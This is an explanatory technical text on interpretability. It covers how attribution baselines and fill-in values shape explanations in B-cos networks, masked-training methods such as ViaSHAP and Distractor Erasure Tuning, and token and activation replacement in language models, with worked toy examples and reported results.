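For example, suppose B is 2 and the input is (3, 4), which has length 5. If a unit's weights are (0.6, 0.8), they point in the same direction as the input, and the unit outputs 5, the maximum possible. A unit with weights (1, 0) has a weighted sum of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, so it outputs only 1.8. During training, the network has to produce a large output for the correct class, which it can do only if its weights line up with patterns typical of that class. This is why a map of the weights often resembles the object in the picture.

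The whole network also collapses to a single matrix for each input. Once the cosines are known, a B-cos layer just multiplies its input by a matrix. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers together gives one matrix W(x), and the network's output is

f(x) = W(x)x

Pixel i's contribution to a class is its value times its entry in the row of W(x) for that class. The network has no biases, so the contributions add up exactly to the class's output before conversion to a probability. W(x) must be recomputed for every input because the cosines change.

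These contributions differ from IG scores, although both sum to the same total. A B-cos unit scales with its input, because the cosine depends only on direction, so Hesse and colleagues' proof also applies to it. IG from zero therefore equals input×gradient. But the gradient includes each feature's effect on the cosine, while W(x) holds the cosine fixed. The unit with weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4) shows the difference.

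| Method, with zero as the reference | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos contributions | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| IG | 2.95 | −1.15 | 1.8 |
| Shapley value | 2.4 | −0.6 | 1.8 |

Setting feature 2 to zero would raise the output from 1.8 to 3, because the input would then line up perfectly with the weights. The B-cos contributions don't show this influence. They accurately describe the matrix that the unit applied to its input, but not why the unit applied it.

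### What zero means for a picture

With three colour channels, a black pixel is three zeros and can't contribute to W(x)x, which is the black cat problem again. Böhle and colleagues avoid this by doubling the channels and encoding each pixel as [r, g, b, 1 − r, 1 − g, 1 − b]. A black pixel becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and a white one (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The six values add up to 3 for every pixel, so dark and bright pixels give the network the same total input. They say that one purpose of this encoding is to remove a bias towards bright regions.

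The encoding also means that no picture corresponds to the zero reference, because a pixel with six zeros would have to be completely dark and completely bright at once. This avoids favouring any colour, but it makes the reference harder to interpret than a black or grey image. Böhle and colleagues add a fixed constant to the network's outputs, after the part that W(x) explains. In their ten-class networks, this constant gives every class a probability of 0.1 at zero. The reference therefore has the same uninformative output that Tan and FRInGe aim for, without a search.

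Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, extended the design to networks with normalisation layers, after removing the biases these layers add. The explanations of their vision transformers are slightly incomplete because a transformer adds a learned code to each patch to mark its position, and the pixel scores omit these codes' contribution to the output.

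### Accuracy and the quality of the maps

The original B-cos networks were about as accurate as conventional ones on ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 69.0 to 69.6 percent for a VGG-11, but fell from 73.3 to 71.7 percent for a ResNet-34 and from 77.3 to 75.4 percent for an InceptionNet. A DenseNet-121 lost 1.1 points with standard training but matched the conventional network's 74.4 percent after longer training. Training and running the networks took up to 60 percent more time. The strongest of the 2023 models exceeded 80 percent accuracy.

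Böhle and colleagues evaluated the maps with a grid pointing game. They joined nine photographs from different classes into a three-by-three grid, asked for an explanation of one class, and measured how much of the positive credit fell on the correct photograph. Over 500 grids, the B-cos contributions came close to a perfect score and beat IG, input×gradient and other methods on the same networks. Unlike deletion and insertion scores, this test doesn't need a replacement for missing pixels. But it only measures whether credit falls in the right ninth of the image, not whether the method divides credit correctly within an object, where the choice of reference matters most.

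An explanation can also add up exactly and still be hard to read. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) examines grid-like patterns in B-cos maps. These patterns can arise when a layer shrinks the image by keeping only every second value. The pattern is a real part of W(x), so it appears in the map, but it gives a doctor no information about the patient. The remedy is to change how the network shrinks the image, because smoothing the map afterwards would make it less exact.

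### Converting existing networks

Training a B-cos network from scratch takes a lot of compute, and it doesn't help people who already have a good model. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) convert trained networks instead. They adapt the first layer to six colour channels without changing its output, remove all the biases, set B to 2 and train the network further. The table shows the ImageNet accuracy of five of their twelve networks.

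| Network | Original | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| ViT-Ti | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| ViTc-L | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% |

On average, the converted networks were 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch. Ten of the twelve reached the accuracy of their counterparts trained from scratch, 5.2 times as fast on average. Five also beat the original network, possibly because they received more training. The strongest original network, a ResNet-50 with newer weights, lost 3.6 points, so conversion can reduce the accuracy of a model that is already highly optimised.

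Arya and colleagues isolated the effect of the biases by converting a ResNet-18 with and without them and repeating the grid pointing game. The version without biases scored 87.6, compared with 47.2 for the version with them, and was slightly more accurate. Biases can therefore account for much of what is missing from an explanation.

Both designs fix the reference at zero, but conversion changes what zero represents, and so what credit is measured against. The original B-cos networks use raw colour values, while the converted ones use normalised values, as most trained networks do. Normalising subtracts the average colour from every pixel, so a pixel of exactly that colour becomes zero in all six channels and gets no credit. The doubled channels can't prevent this, because each extra channel is now just the negative of another. A converted network can therefore give credit to a black cat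 but not to a cat of average colour.

Researchers have extended B-cos networks to other kinds of model. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) applies them to image generation. *FaCT* (2025) traces predictions through learned concepts as well as pixels, using a concept encoder that also has no bias terms.

### Language models

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, converted BERT and two related language models to B-cos models while training them to classify text. They set B to 1.5 and attributed each prediction to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or parts of words. The reference is therefore an embedding of zeros, which needn't correspond to any word.

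Accuracy fell by at most about 1 percentage point for classifying news articles and detecting hate speech, and by 4.21 points for judging whether film reviews were positive. To test the explanations, Wang, Rao and colleagues masked the highest-ranked words and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell, with a larger fall indicating a better explanation.

| Explanation | News | Film reviews | Hate speech |
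|---|---|---|---|
| Best post-hoc method on ordinary BERT | 52.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| Best post-hoc method on B-cos BERT | 58.0 | 70.1 | 44.9 |
| B-cos explanation on B-cos BERT | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |

B-cos explanations improve on the best methods for ordinary BERT by an average of 14.6 points. They improve on the best methods for the same B-cos model by 8.7 points, which is a fairer measure of the explanation itself because the model doesn't change. In a text version of the pointing game, which doesn't mask anything, the B-cos explanation scored highest on two of the three datasets. On the third, film reviews, it scored 70.3, slightly below the 71.3 that sampled Shapley values scored on ordinary BERT. B-cos explanations were also at least nine times as fast to compute as the other strong methods.

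Strong alignment can make the model itself worse. In the hate-speech test data, 49 percent of the examples containing the word "black" had a positive label. Ordinary BERT predicted that label for 53 percent of them, the standard B-cos model for 57 percent, and a version with B set to 2.5 for 74 percent. A clear explanation could help a developer notice this bias, but the design that produced it also strengthened the bias.

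### Graph networks

*B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) applies the design to graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected items such as the atoms in a molecule. Each item, or node, combines information from its neighbours. The network can collapse to one matrix only if it adds up this information rather than, for example, taking the maximum.

The effect on accuracy varied more than it did for images. The F1 score fell from 0.80 to 0.72 on a dataset of compounds screened against lung cancer and from 0.79 to 0.73 on an HIV dataset, and stayed at 0.69 on an artificial task. It rose from 0.86 to 0.93 on handwritten digits represented as graphs, but the size of that gain is uncertain because the conventional network scores about 0.90 on the same digits in the comparison of explanations.

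Groß and colleagues tested the explanations on three datasets where they knew which nodes determined the correct answer. If eight nodes did, for example, they compared those eight with the eight that the explanation ranked highest. The table gives the Jaccard index of the two sets.

| Dataset | B-cos | IG from zero |
|---|---|---|
| Random graphs with an added shape | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Molecules with two halogen atoms on a ring | 0.96 | 0.83 |
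| Handwritten digits | 0.91 | 0.63 |

B-cos explanations matched the known nodes much better and took about 1 millisecond each instead of 60 to 80. But Groß and colleagues ran IG on a conventional network, so both the networks and the explanation methods differed. The B-cos network may have relied more on the right nodes, or its explanations may have described its behaviour better. Groß and colleagues acknowledge that this test measures agreement with a known answer, not faithfulness to the model's computation.

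In the graph networks, attributions also depend on how features are encoded. For the digits, Groß and colleagues added a channel for 1 minus the brightness, so that dark regions could receive credit. The position of each region has no such second channel, and a coordinate of zero only marks the origin, so moving the origin would change how much credit a position could get. Some of their maps highlight the corners of the picture because of the position features. In the molecule data, the network adds information about chemical bonds to the messages between atoms. This information acts like a bias, so the atoms' scores alone don't have to add up to the output.

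### Asking about another reference

When a network's structure fixes the reference, attributions consistently measure what each feature contributed compared with zero, but someone who uses a different baseline still gets a different answer. For the bias-free network ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and the input (1, 1), IG from (0, 0) gives (2, −1). From (1, 3), where the output is also 0, IG gives (0, 1), which reverses the ranking. As the theorem of Jia and colleagues implies, removing the biases doesn't provide baseline invariance, and it avoids conflicting attributions only as long as everyone uses zero as the baseline.

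With an additive model, a user can answer the new question by subtracting one map from the other. Here the difference still adds up to the change in output, but it can credit the wrong features. At (1, 3) the unit is off, so its map is (0, 0), and subtracting this from the map at (1, 1) leaves (2, −1). Feature 1 gets a score of 2 even though its value is the same in both inputs. To compare with (1, 3), a user has to run IG from there, and the one-gradient shortcut generally doesn't work for lines that don't start at zero.

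B-cos networks can directly answer one kind of contrastive question, namely why the network preferred one class to another. Böhle and colleagues subtract one class's map from the other's for the same picture. Both maps use the same input and reference, so the difference shows which pixels favoured each class. This can explain why a network chose one animal over another, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants to compare a patient's scan with a healthy one.

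A reference fixed by the network's structure is harder to change without anyone noticing. Kindermans and colleagues shift every input and rely on the network's biases to cancel the shift. In a network without biases, a developer who changes what zero stands for generally has to retrain the network and will probably get different predictions. But the developer can still choose what zero stands for before training, for example by recording income as the difference from a typical income. To judge such an explanation, an auditor needs to know how the developer encoded the data as well as how the network works.

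## Training a model for masked inputs and stable attributions

Removing a network's biases gives zero a special role, but it doesn't prepare the network for inputs with missing parts. Developers can do that by hiding some features in the training data. The model then learns to predict from whatever remains, so a partly masked input is no longer out-of-distribution when an attribution method creates one. This could ease the trade-off between removing information and keeping inputs realistic, because even a plain grey square would be a normal input for such a model.

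### Image networks without masked training

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how ordinary networks respond to masks. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and ran a ResNet-50 on the results. As more patches disappeared, the network increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. In one example, it classified a flatworm behind randomly placed black squares as a crossword puzzle. They call this effect missingness bias.

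The bias also affects attributions. LIME, which hides random parts of a picture, was run with eight fill colours, and the top-ranked patches were compared for all 28 pairs of colours. On the ResNet-50, the explanations agreed only slightly more than random ones did.

With a vision transformer, software can leave out patches of an image instead of painting over them. The transformer in this study usually kept its original prediction even with large parts of the picture missing. Its LIME explanations were the same for every fill colour because the method no longer used one. This required no special training. However, a patch is either present or absent, so the approach doesn't suit methods such as IG that change the input gradually. Having only one way to represent absence also makes the explanations consistent, but doesn't show that they are right.

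Jain and colleagues then retrained both networks with half of the patches removed at random. The transformer's behaviour hardly changed, but the ResNet kept its original prediction much more often as patches were removed. Retraining also made a deletion test more informative. On the original ResNet, removing the patches that its own LIME explanation ranked highest changed predictions about as quickly as removing random ones. On the retrained ResNet, removing the top-ranked patches changed predictions clearly faster than removing random patches or those ranked highest by another network's explanation.

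This is good evidence that masked training reduces missingness bias. It doesn't show that the retrained ResNet's explanations agree across fill colours, because Jain and colleagues didn't repeat the eight-colour comparison on it. They also don't report how retraining affected its accuracy on intact photographs.

### Fine-tuning language models on masked text

Some language models already have a symbol for a missing word, because they were initially trained to guess hidden words. But that training usually hides only 12 or 15 percent of the text, while a deletion test eventually hides all of it. A model can also lose its ability to handle the symbol when developers fine-tune it on complete texts.

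In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) change the fine-tuning so that the model learns to handle masked inputs. They leave half of the texts in each training batch intact and mask a random share of each of the others, from 0 to 100 percent. The intact texts preserve accuracy on normal inputs, while the varying masking rates prepare the model for every stage of a deletion test.

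They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on 16 classification datasets and found no loss of accuracy on unmasked text. The method needed roughly twice as many passes through the training data. On two artificial reasoning datasets, training the larger version of RoBERTa was unstable in up to three of five runs.

When every word is hidden, only the length of the text remains, so a model should do about as well as always guessing the most common class. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that, while those with masked fine-tuning roughly matched it.

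Madsen and colleagues also checked the masks that attribution methods produce, since these methods don't hide words at random. They recorded the model's internal activations on randomly masked texts, then used a statistical test to look for unusual activations when an attribution method chose the words to hide. Only masked fine-tuning gave consistently normal results. They note that this test can detect out-of-distribution inputs but can't prove that there are none.

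They then compared attribution methods by hiding the top-ranked words in steps and recomputing the ranking after each step. The table gives the area between the resulting performance curve and the curve for hiding random words. Higher values are better, and a negative value means the method did worse than random. All four methods distinguish words that support the prediction from words that oppose it.

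| Method | Film reviews | Artificial stories |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| IG | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Input×gradient | −3.7 | 19.7 |

Leave-one-out hides one word at a time and measures the change in output. Beam search searches for the masking order that scores best on the test itself. Both methods use the same mask symbol as the test, which may explain some of their advantage on the film reviews. On the artificial stories, IG did as well as leave-one-out.

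Madsen and colleagues trained and tested using only the mask symbol to replace words. Their method makes that symbol a normal input but doesn't prepare the model for other ways of removing a word, such as the random replacements that changed the output so much in Lu's experiments on film reviews.

### ViaSHAP

Masked training can also teach a network to produce its own attributions. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViaSHAP, a network that first calculates Shapley values and then adds them up to make its prediction.

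ViaSHAP has two forerunners, the ShapNets of Wang and colleagues and HarsanyiNet (2023). HarsanyiNet obtains Shapley values in a single pass through a specially designed network. ViaSHAP doesn't require a particular architecture, but the model must be trainable with gradients, which excludes ordinary decision trees.

Training repeats four steps for each record x:

1. The network outputs one score φᵢ(x) for each feature.
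2. It adds up the scores to get the output F(x), which a further function can convert into a probability. An ordinary prediction loss compares the result with the true label.
3. The software picks a random set S of features, replaces all the others with their fill-in values and runs the network on this masked record, x_S.
4. A second loss compares the output for the masked record with the scores that the features in S received in step 1.

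For a single output, the total loss is

L = prediction loss + β × E_S[(F(x_S) − F(b) − Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ(x))²]

Here b is the record containing only fill-in values, and β weights the second loss. The standard settings are β = 10 and 32 random sets per record. The sampling draws very small and very large sets more often, following the weights that make this kind of regression produce Shapley values.

The toy credit score, min(x₁, 1) + 0.5·x₂, shows what the second loss adds. The applicant has an income of 2 and a job tenure of 1, and the fill-in is (0, 0). Scores of (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) both add up to the correct output of 1.5, so the prediction loss is the same for both. But when the software masks tenure, the output is 1, so an income score of 1 has a squared error of 0 and an income score of 0.5 has an error of 0.25. Masking income gives the same two errors, so the second loss is lower for (1,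 0.5), the correct Shapley values.

Alkhatib and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained network would produce exact Shapley values. Their proof assumes that the second loss can reach zero, which is possible only for an additive model. For example, for F = x₁x₂ with input (1, 1) and fill-in (0, 0), the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5), but the output is 0 when either feature is masked, so even the correct scores have an error of 0.25 for each feature.

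The result should still hold for a sufficiently flexible network whose output at the fill-in is zero, since Shapley values have the lowest second loss for any given set of predictions. But the example shows that the second loss also has the side effect of discouraging interactions between features, more strongly as β increases. This could help with poor baselines, because their effect is more predictable in an additive model.

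### Accuracy and agreement with KernelSHAP

Alkhatib and colleagues tested ViaSHAP on 25 tabular datasets. The most accurate version uses a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. It had the best average rank of the seven models compared, but its advantage over XGBoost and random forests, two strong tree-based methods, was not statistically significant. All the models used their default settings. The table gives the AUC for five of the datasets.

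| Dataset | ViaSHAP | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.914 | 0.928 | 0.913 |
| Electricity | 0.930 | 0.973 | 0.970 |
| Heloc | 0.788 | 0.767 | 0.779 |
| PC2 | 0.827 | 0.646 | 0.631 |
| First-order theorem proving | 0.822 | 0.858 | 0.855 |

Versions of ViaSHAP built from small conventional networks were significantly less accurate than the Kolmogorov–Arnold version, even when they had as many parameters.

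The second loss itself doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. Compared with an identical network trained without it, ViaSHAP had a higher AUC on 15 datasets, a lower AUC on six and the same AUC on four. Most of the differences were small, but on PC2 the AUC rose from 0.458 to 0.827.

To check the explanations, Alkhatib and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on the trained ViaSHAP networks until its estimates converged. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a model's outputs on many masked inputs. With the standard settings, the median rank correlation between its scores and ViaSHAP's was about 0.75 across the 25 datasets. The correlation ranged from about 0.3 on the hardest datasets to 0.96 on Adult.

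The median rose to about 0.92 when the researchers removed the function that converts the output into a probability. Removing it raised the AUC on nine datasets and lowered it on 14, including PC2, where it fell from 0.827 to 0.659. Alkhatib and colleagues conclude that the function generally makes no significant difference to accuracy, but report that their statistical test rejected the hypothesis of no difference. Increasing β also brought the explanations closer to KernelSHAP's, until very high values prevented the network from learning properly.

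ViaSHAP's main practical advantage is speed. Explaining 1,000 predictions on the Adult data took 57 seconds with KernelSHAP and 0.003 seconds with ViaSHAP. On a dataset with 220 features, KernelSHAP took almost 12 hours, while ViaSHAP was as fast as before.

### The fill-in is still a choice

ViaSHAP's agreement with KernelSHAP shows that it calculates Shapley values well for a particular fill-in, but not that the fill-in is suitable. In the toy example, networks trained perfectly with the fill-ins (0, 0) and (1.5, 0) would rank the features in opposite orders, even though both would predict 1.5 for the applicant (the second by adding a constant of 1).

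As with ShapNets, the developer of a ViaSHAP model chooses before training what reference value replaces a masked feature. The default is the feature's average. A user who wants a different reference has to retrain the network or return to a post-hoc method. Ji and colleagues list four constraints that Shapley-based networks impose on their attributions, but none restricts the choice of reference. The constraints are efficiency (completeness), linearity, nullity (specificity) and symmetry.

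The standard loss also pushes the network's output for the fill-in towards zero, which corresponds to a probability of one half in a two-class problem. FRInGe searches for an input for which an already trained model gives the classes equal probabilities, whereas ViaSHAP starts with an input and trains the model to produce a neutral output for it.

This can conflict with accurate prediction. If 90 percent of borrowers repay their loans, a model probably shouldn't give the average borrower a 50 percent chance. Alkhatib and colleagues raise this problem for unbalanced data and offer a version that adds a learned constant to the prediction. Adding the constant made no significant difference to accuracy or explanation quality. One reason may be that they had already balanced the classes in the training data for two-class problems.

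They also tried training with a marginal average over 128 real records, which worked much worse than using one artificial record. The table compares the two fill-ins on five of the 14 datasets they tested. Rank correlation measures agreement with KernelSHAP, which used the same fill-in as the network.

| Dataset | AUC, average values | AUC, marginal | Rank correlation, average values | Rank correlation, marginal |
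|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.919 | 0.888 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Elevators | 0.936 | 0.875 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Helena | 0.868 | 0.850 | 0.70 | −0.01 |
| House 16H | 0.949 | 0.929 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| JM1 | 0.686 | 0.711 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

JM1 was the only one of the 14 datasets on which marginal training gave a more accurate model. Alkhatib and colleagues say the problem needs further investigation. One possible explanation is that a replacement value from another record looks like any other value, so the network can't distinguish missing features from observed ones. An exact average is easier to recognise, at least for a continuous feature that rarely takes that value.

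This result also makes ViaSHAP hard to use with reference groups. A lender could compare an applicant with successful applicants by using the successful ones as SHAP's background, but training ViaSHAP on a similar background might produce a less accurate model with unreliable scores.

### Fitting a finished model to a fill-in

In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) adjust a trained image classifier to suit the values that replace masked pixels. Their explanation is a mask that keeps some pixels and replaces the rest with values drawn from a chosen distribution Q. They look for the smallest set of kept pixels that leaves the output almost unchanged, on average over these replacements.

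A poor Q makes this set unnecessarily large, because even replacing an irrelevant patch of sky can disrupt the output. Searching through every possible distribution would be impractical, and a fragile model might not have a good one. Bhalla and colleagues therefore choose Q first and change the model to fit it. Their method, Distractor Erasure Tuning, makes a copy of the classifier and repeats three steps:

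1. Search for a small mask for each training image that preserves the copy's output.
2. Round the mask so that it either keeps or replaces each pixel.
3. Train the copy to give the same output for the masked and complete images, while keeping its predictions on complete images close to those of the original model.

The experiments tested the method with ResNet-18 networks on handwritten digits with distracting backgrounds, chest X-rays and photographs of faces. The tuned networks made the same predictions as the original networks on at least 99.5 percent of intact images. On masked images, their predictions matched the original networks' predictions for the intact versions at least 97.5 percent of the time.

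For the X-rays, the researchers added a faint patch of noise to every healthy image and confirmed that the original network relied on it. They then used the Jaccard index to measure how closely the highlighted pixels matched the patch. The tuned network's explanations scored 0.82, compared with 0.53 for the best competing method on the original network. On the digits, the scores were 0.46 and 0.39.

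Bhalla and colleagues also tested networks manipulated so that their gradients pointed to a meaningless corner of the image. Gradient-based explanations became much worse, while those from the tuned networks changed relatively little.

A small mask shows which features are enough to preserve an output with a particular fill-in, so preferring small masks can favor a fill-in that hides something the user wants to know. Suppose the lender in the toy credit score example wants the smallest set of features that keeps the applicant's output at 1.5. With the fill-in (1.5, 0), tenure alone is enough, because replacing an income of 2 with 1.5 does not change the output. With (0, 0), the set must include both features. The smaller set leaves out income, although income supplied two thirds of the score.

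Tuning also changes the model. The tuned version can make the same predictions as the original on complete images while being less sensitive to the background, so its explanations may not show a weakness in the original. This matters less if the developer deploys the tuned version, since users then see explanations of the model that makes the decisions.

### What the model learns a missing feature to mean

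These methods all train models on masked inputs, but they teach them to produce different outputs.

| Model | Fill-in during training | Desired output for a masked input | Fill-in in later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained ResNet | Black | The true label | Black |
| Masked RoBERTa | Mask symbol | The true label | Mask symbol |
| ViaSHAP | Average values | The sum of the visible features' scores | Average values |
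| Distractor Erasure Tuning | One colour per image, drawn from around the average | The output for the complete image | Average colour |

Distractor Erasure Tuning comes closest to training with several fill-ins, because it draws a colour at random for each image, but Bhalla and colleagues evaluated it only with the average colour. None of these tests shows whether a trained model's explanations stay the same with a fill-in not used in training. The eight-colour comparison could have tested this, but Jain and colleagues applied it only to networks without masked training.

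The desired output also affects which features receive credit. A model trained to predict the true label from a masked input estimates a conditional average, which spreads credit between correlated features. Suppose half of a lender's training records are (2, 1) and the other half are (0, 0), so each feature determines the other. The model can then predict the applicant's full score of 1.5 from either income or tenure alone. With both features hidden, its best prediction is the average score, 0.75. The applicant's Shapley values for income and tenure are therefore 0.375 each.

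If income and tenure had been unrelated in the training data, with the same values equally common, income would have scored 0.5 and tenure 0.25. Income would then have ranked first instead of tying with tenure, even though the credit formula and the applicant were the same.

Masked training therefore solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs without settling which comparison the explanation should make.

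### Answers hidden in the mask

Training on masked inputs creates a new risk that the model will learn to classify from the mask instead of the visible features. Suppose developers jointly train one network to select which pixels to keep and another to classify the result. The first network could keep only a pixel in the top left corner for every cat and only one in the top right corner for every dog. The second could then classify the pictures perfectly from the pixel's position, and the explanation would look short and accurate while revealing nothing about the animals.

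Jethani and colleagues warned in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) that a classifier can learn to predict the label from the mask itself. One remedy is to train the classifier separately on random masks, which contain no information about the label.

Jain and colleagues' retraining, masked fine-tuning and ViaSHAP all use random masks. In remove-and-retrain tests, researchers instead hide the features that an explanation ranks highest and train a new model on what remains. Madsen and colleagues criticise these tests because the masks leak the true label. For example, if the masks hide words near the start of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones, the new model can learn the label from the positions of the gaps.

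Distractor Erasure Tuning has less protection against masks whose shape gives away the class, because its masks depend on the model's output for each image and the model then trains on them. Some evidence suggests that the masks do more than encode the class. They overlapped strongly with the added patch in the X-rays, and they generally beat gradient-based explanations even on the original networks, which had never trained on the masks. A more direct test would keep a mask's shape but fill the visible area with pixels from an unrelated picture. If the tuned model still predicted the first picture's class, it would be using the mask's shape to identify the class.

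Even after a model is trained with random masks, someone can still search for a mask that makes the remaining words misleading. For example, hiding "not" in "not good" makes a negative review look positive. Madsen and colleagues note that methods that separate supporting from opposing words can push the model towards the opposite label, so its performance falls below the level it reaches with all the words hidden. On the film reviews, beam search scored 187 percent on a scale where 100 percent was supposed to be the theoretical best. This shows that an explanation can score extremely well by finding a misleading fragment of the text. It isn't leakage through the mask, because the model is responding to the visible words.

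### Training for stable attributions

Developers can also add a penalty for undesirable attributions to the training loss. Erion and colleagues, who introduced Expected Gradients, use a loss of the form

prediction loss + λ × penalty(attributions)

where λ sets the importance of the penalty. The penalty might favour maps that are smooth or that give most of the credit to a few features. ShapNets can use similar penalties cheaply because they calculate attributions along with each prediction.

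These penalties push the model toward attributions with a desired pattern for the baseline used in training. They don't require the same pattern for other baselines. Even if the maps for a black and a white baseline are both smooth, they can highlight different areas.

A penalty could instead target the disagreement itself, by explaining each training input with two baselines and penalising the difference between the scores. None of the methods in this section does this. A short calculation suggests why it could be costly. In an additive model, where gᵢ is feature i's part of the output, the squared difference between the scores for baselines b and b′ is

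Σᵢ [gᵢ(bᵢ) − gᵢ(b′ᵢ)]²

The model can reduce this penalty only by responding more similarly to the two baselines. With the baselines (0, 0) and (1.5, 0), the toy credit score has a penalty of 1. To remove it, the model would have to add as much to the score for no income as for an income of 1.5, which would make its predictions wrong. For x₁ − x₂, the function behind Jia and colleagues' theorem, a linear model could make the attribution scores agree for the baselines (−1, −1) and (1, 1) only by ignoring both features.

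The conflict disappears if the baselines use values that never occur in real data. A lender could add several codes for "income unknown" and train the model to treat them all alike, without changing its predictions for any real income. A language model could learn several mask symbols in the same way. The explanations would then agree across those codes or symbols, but they might not agree across real incomes or words used as baselines.

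## Replacing tokens and activations in language models

Masked training gives a model a standard symbol for a missing word. Autoregressive language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually have no such symbol, so researchers have to choose a replacement. They also have to choose one when they test what a part of the model does by replacing its output.

### Choosing a token that means nothing

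Language models turn each token into an embedding (a list of numbers), so to treat a token as missing, a researcher must either delete it or choose an embedding to replace its own.

| Replacement | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | Training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings | It doesn't correspond to any word |
| Padding token, which fills unused space | It is usually in the vocabulary already | Its embedding may happen to lie close to a real word |
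| Mask token | Some models learn that it can stand for any word | Other models never see it in training |
| Deletion | It adds no filler | It changes the length of the text |
| Another word | The sentence can still look normal | The new word has a meaning of its own |

The argument for a zero baseline comes from Sundararajan and colleagues. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) suggests, however, that a zero baseline may be why IG showed no clear pattern in the paper's test. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues for using the mask token rather than the padding token, because training should leave the mask token about equally close to every word.

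*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compared a model's outputs on texts made up entirely of mask tokens or entirely of padding tokens. With 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 for the mask and 1.12 for padding, so switching from mask to padding in a complete method would lower the total credit by 1.05 for any 100-token text. With a single token, the output was 1.36 for the mask and 1.40 for padding, so the mask is close to neutral only in longer texts.

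Sequential IG also uses a separate baseline for each word, in which the mask replaces that word and the rest of the sentence stays the same. Before any rescaling, a word's score therefore equals the fall in output when the mask replaces it, which the leave-one-out method measures directly.

Anyone designing a baseline must also choose whether to replace the markers that open and close a text. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) keeps them unchanged in the baseline so that they score zero. This makes the explanation easier to read, but it would hide any influence the markers had on the prediction, just as a black baseline hides the influence of a black cat's pixels.

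The choice of replacement also affects tests of explanations. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that deleting tokens can shift the input away from the training data, and that results are comparable only when every method faces the same replacement. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) ran its token-removal test with zero embeddings and again with padding tokens. With padding, one of its methods came first or tied for first in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and its ranking against competing methods stayed the same for the LLaMA and Qwen models. This is reassuring about the ranking, but it doesn't measure how much an attribution map changes with its baseline. The test was also meant to avoid tokens that mark the start or end of a text, because models can direct a lot of attention to them, but Qwen uses the same token for padding and the end of a text.

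A replacement can also change how the model divides up the rest of the input. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) studied DNABERT-2, a DNA language model that groups letters into tokens of varying length. A sequence of 512 letters took up 111.5 tokens on average. After the test replaced 300 letters with "N", the standard symbol for an unknown letter, the average rose to 445.9. The model's output could then change because of the new grouping, the missing letters, or both.

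### Models that learn a mask token

Madsen and colleagues' masked fine-tuning makes the mask token a normal input for text classifiers. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a diffusion language model, for which the mask is a normal input from the start because the model learns to write by filling in masked text. The paper uses the mask embedding as the baseline for IG. IG still passes through points partway between the mask embedding and a real word's embedding, which don't occur in training.

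*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) also replaces words with a mask token and claims that this avoids out-of-distribution inputs. This claim is convincing only for models trained to interpret that token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that autoregressive models have no trained baseline of this kind, and that zero embeddings and padding tokens are out of distribution for them.

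B-cos language models avoid the choice of token by fixing the reference at a zero embedding.

### Switching off part of a model

A language model of the usual type, a transformer, contains many attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and blocks called MLPs, which process the information at each position. Researchers look for circuits, small sets of these parts and their connections that can carry out a particular behaviour. To test whether a part matters, they ablate it, which means replacing its output while the rest of the model runs as usual. Three replacements are common:

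- Zero ablation sets the output to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation uses the part's output on another prompt.

A small example shows how they can disagree. Suppose a model's score for "Mary" as the next word is the sum of two heads' outputs. Head 1 adds 5 whenever the next word should be a name. Head 2 adds 2 if the name should be Mary and subtracts 2 if it should be John. On a prompt where the next word should be Mary, the score is 5 + 2 = 7. The table shows how far the score falls when one head's output is replaced.

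| Replacement | Fall without head 1 | Fall without head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 2 |
| Average over prompts that call for Mary or John equally often | 0 | 2 |
| Output on a prompt that calls for John | 0 | 4 |

Head 1 is the more important part under zero ablation, but replacing its output with the mean changes nothing because that output is the same on every prompt in the average. The fall from ablating a head equals the head's output minus its replacement, so it depends on the choice of replacement, just as a feature's attribution in an additive model depends on its baseline.

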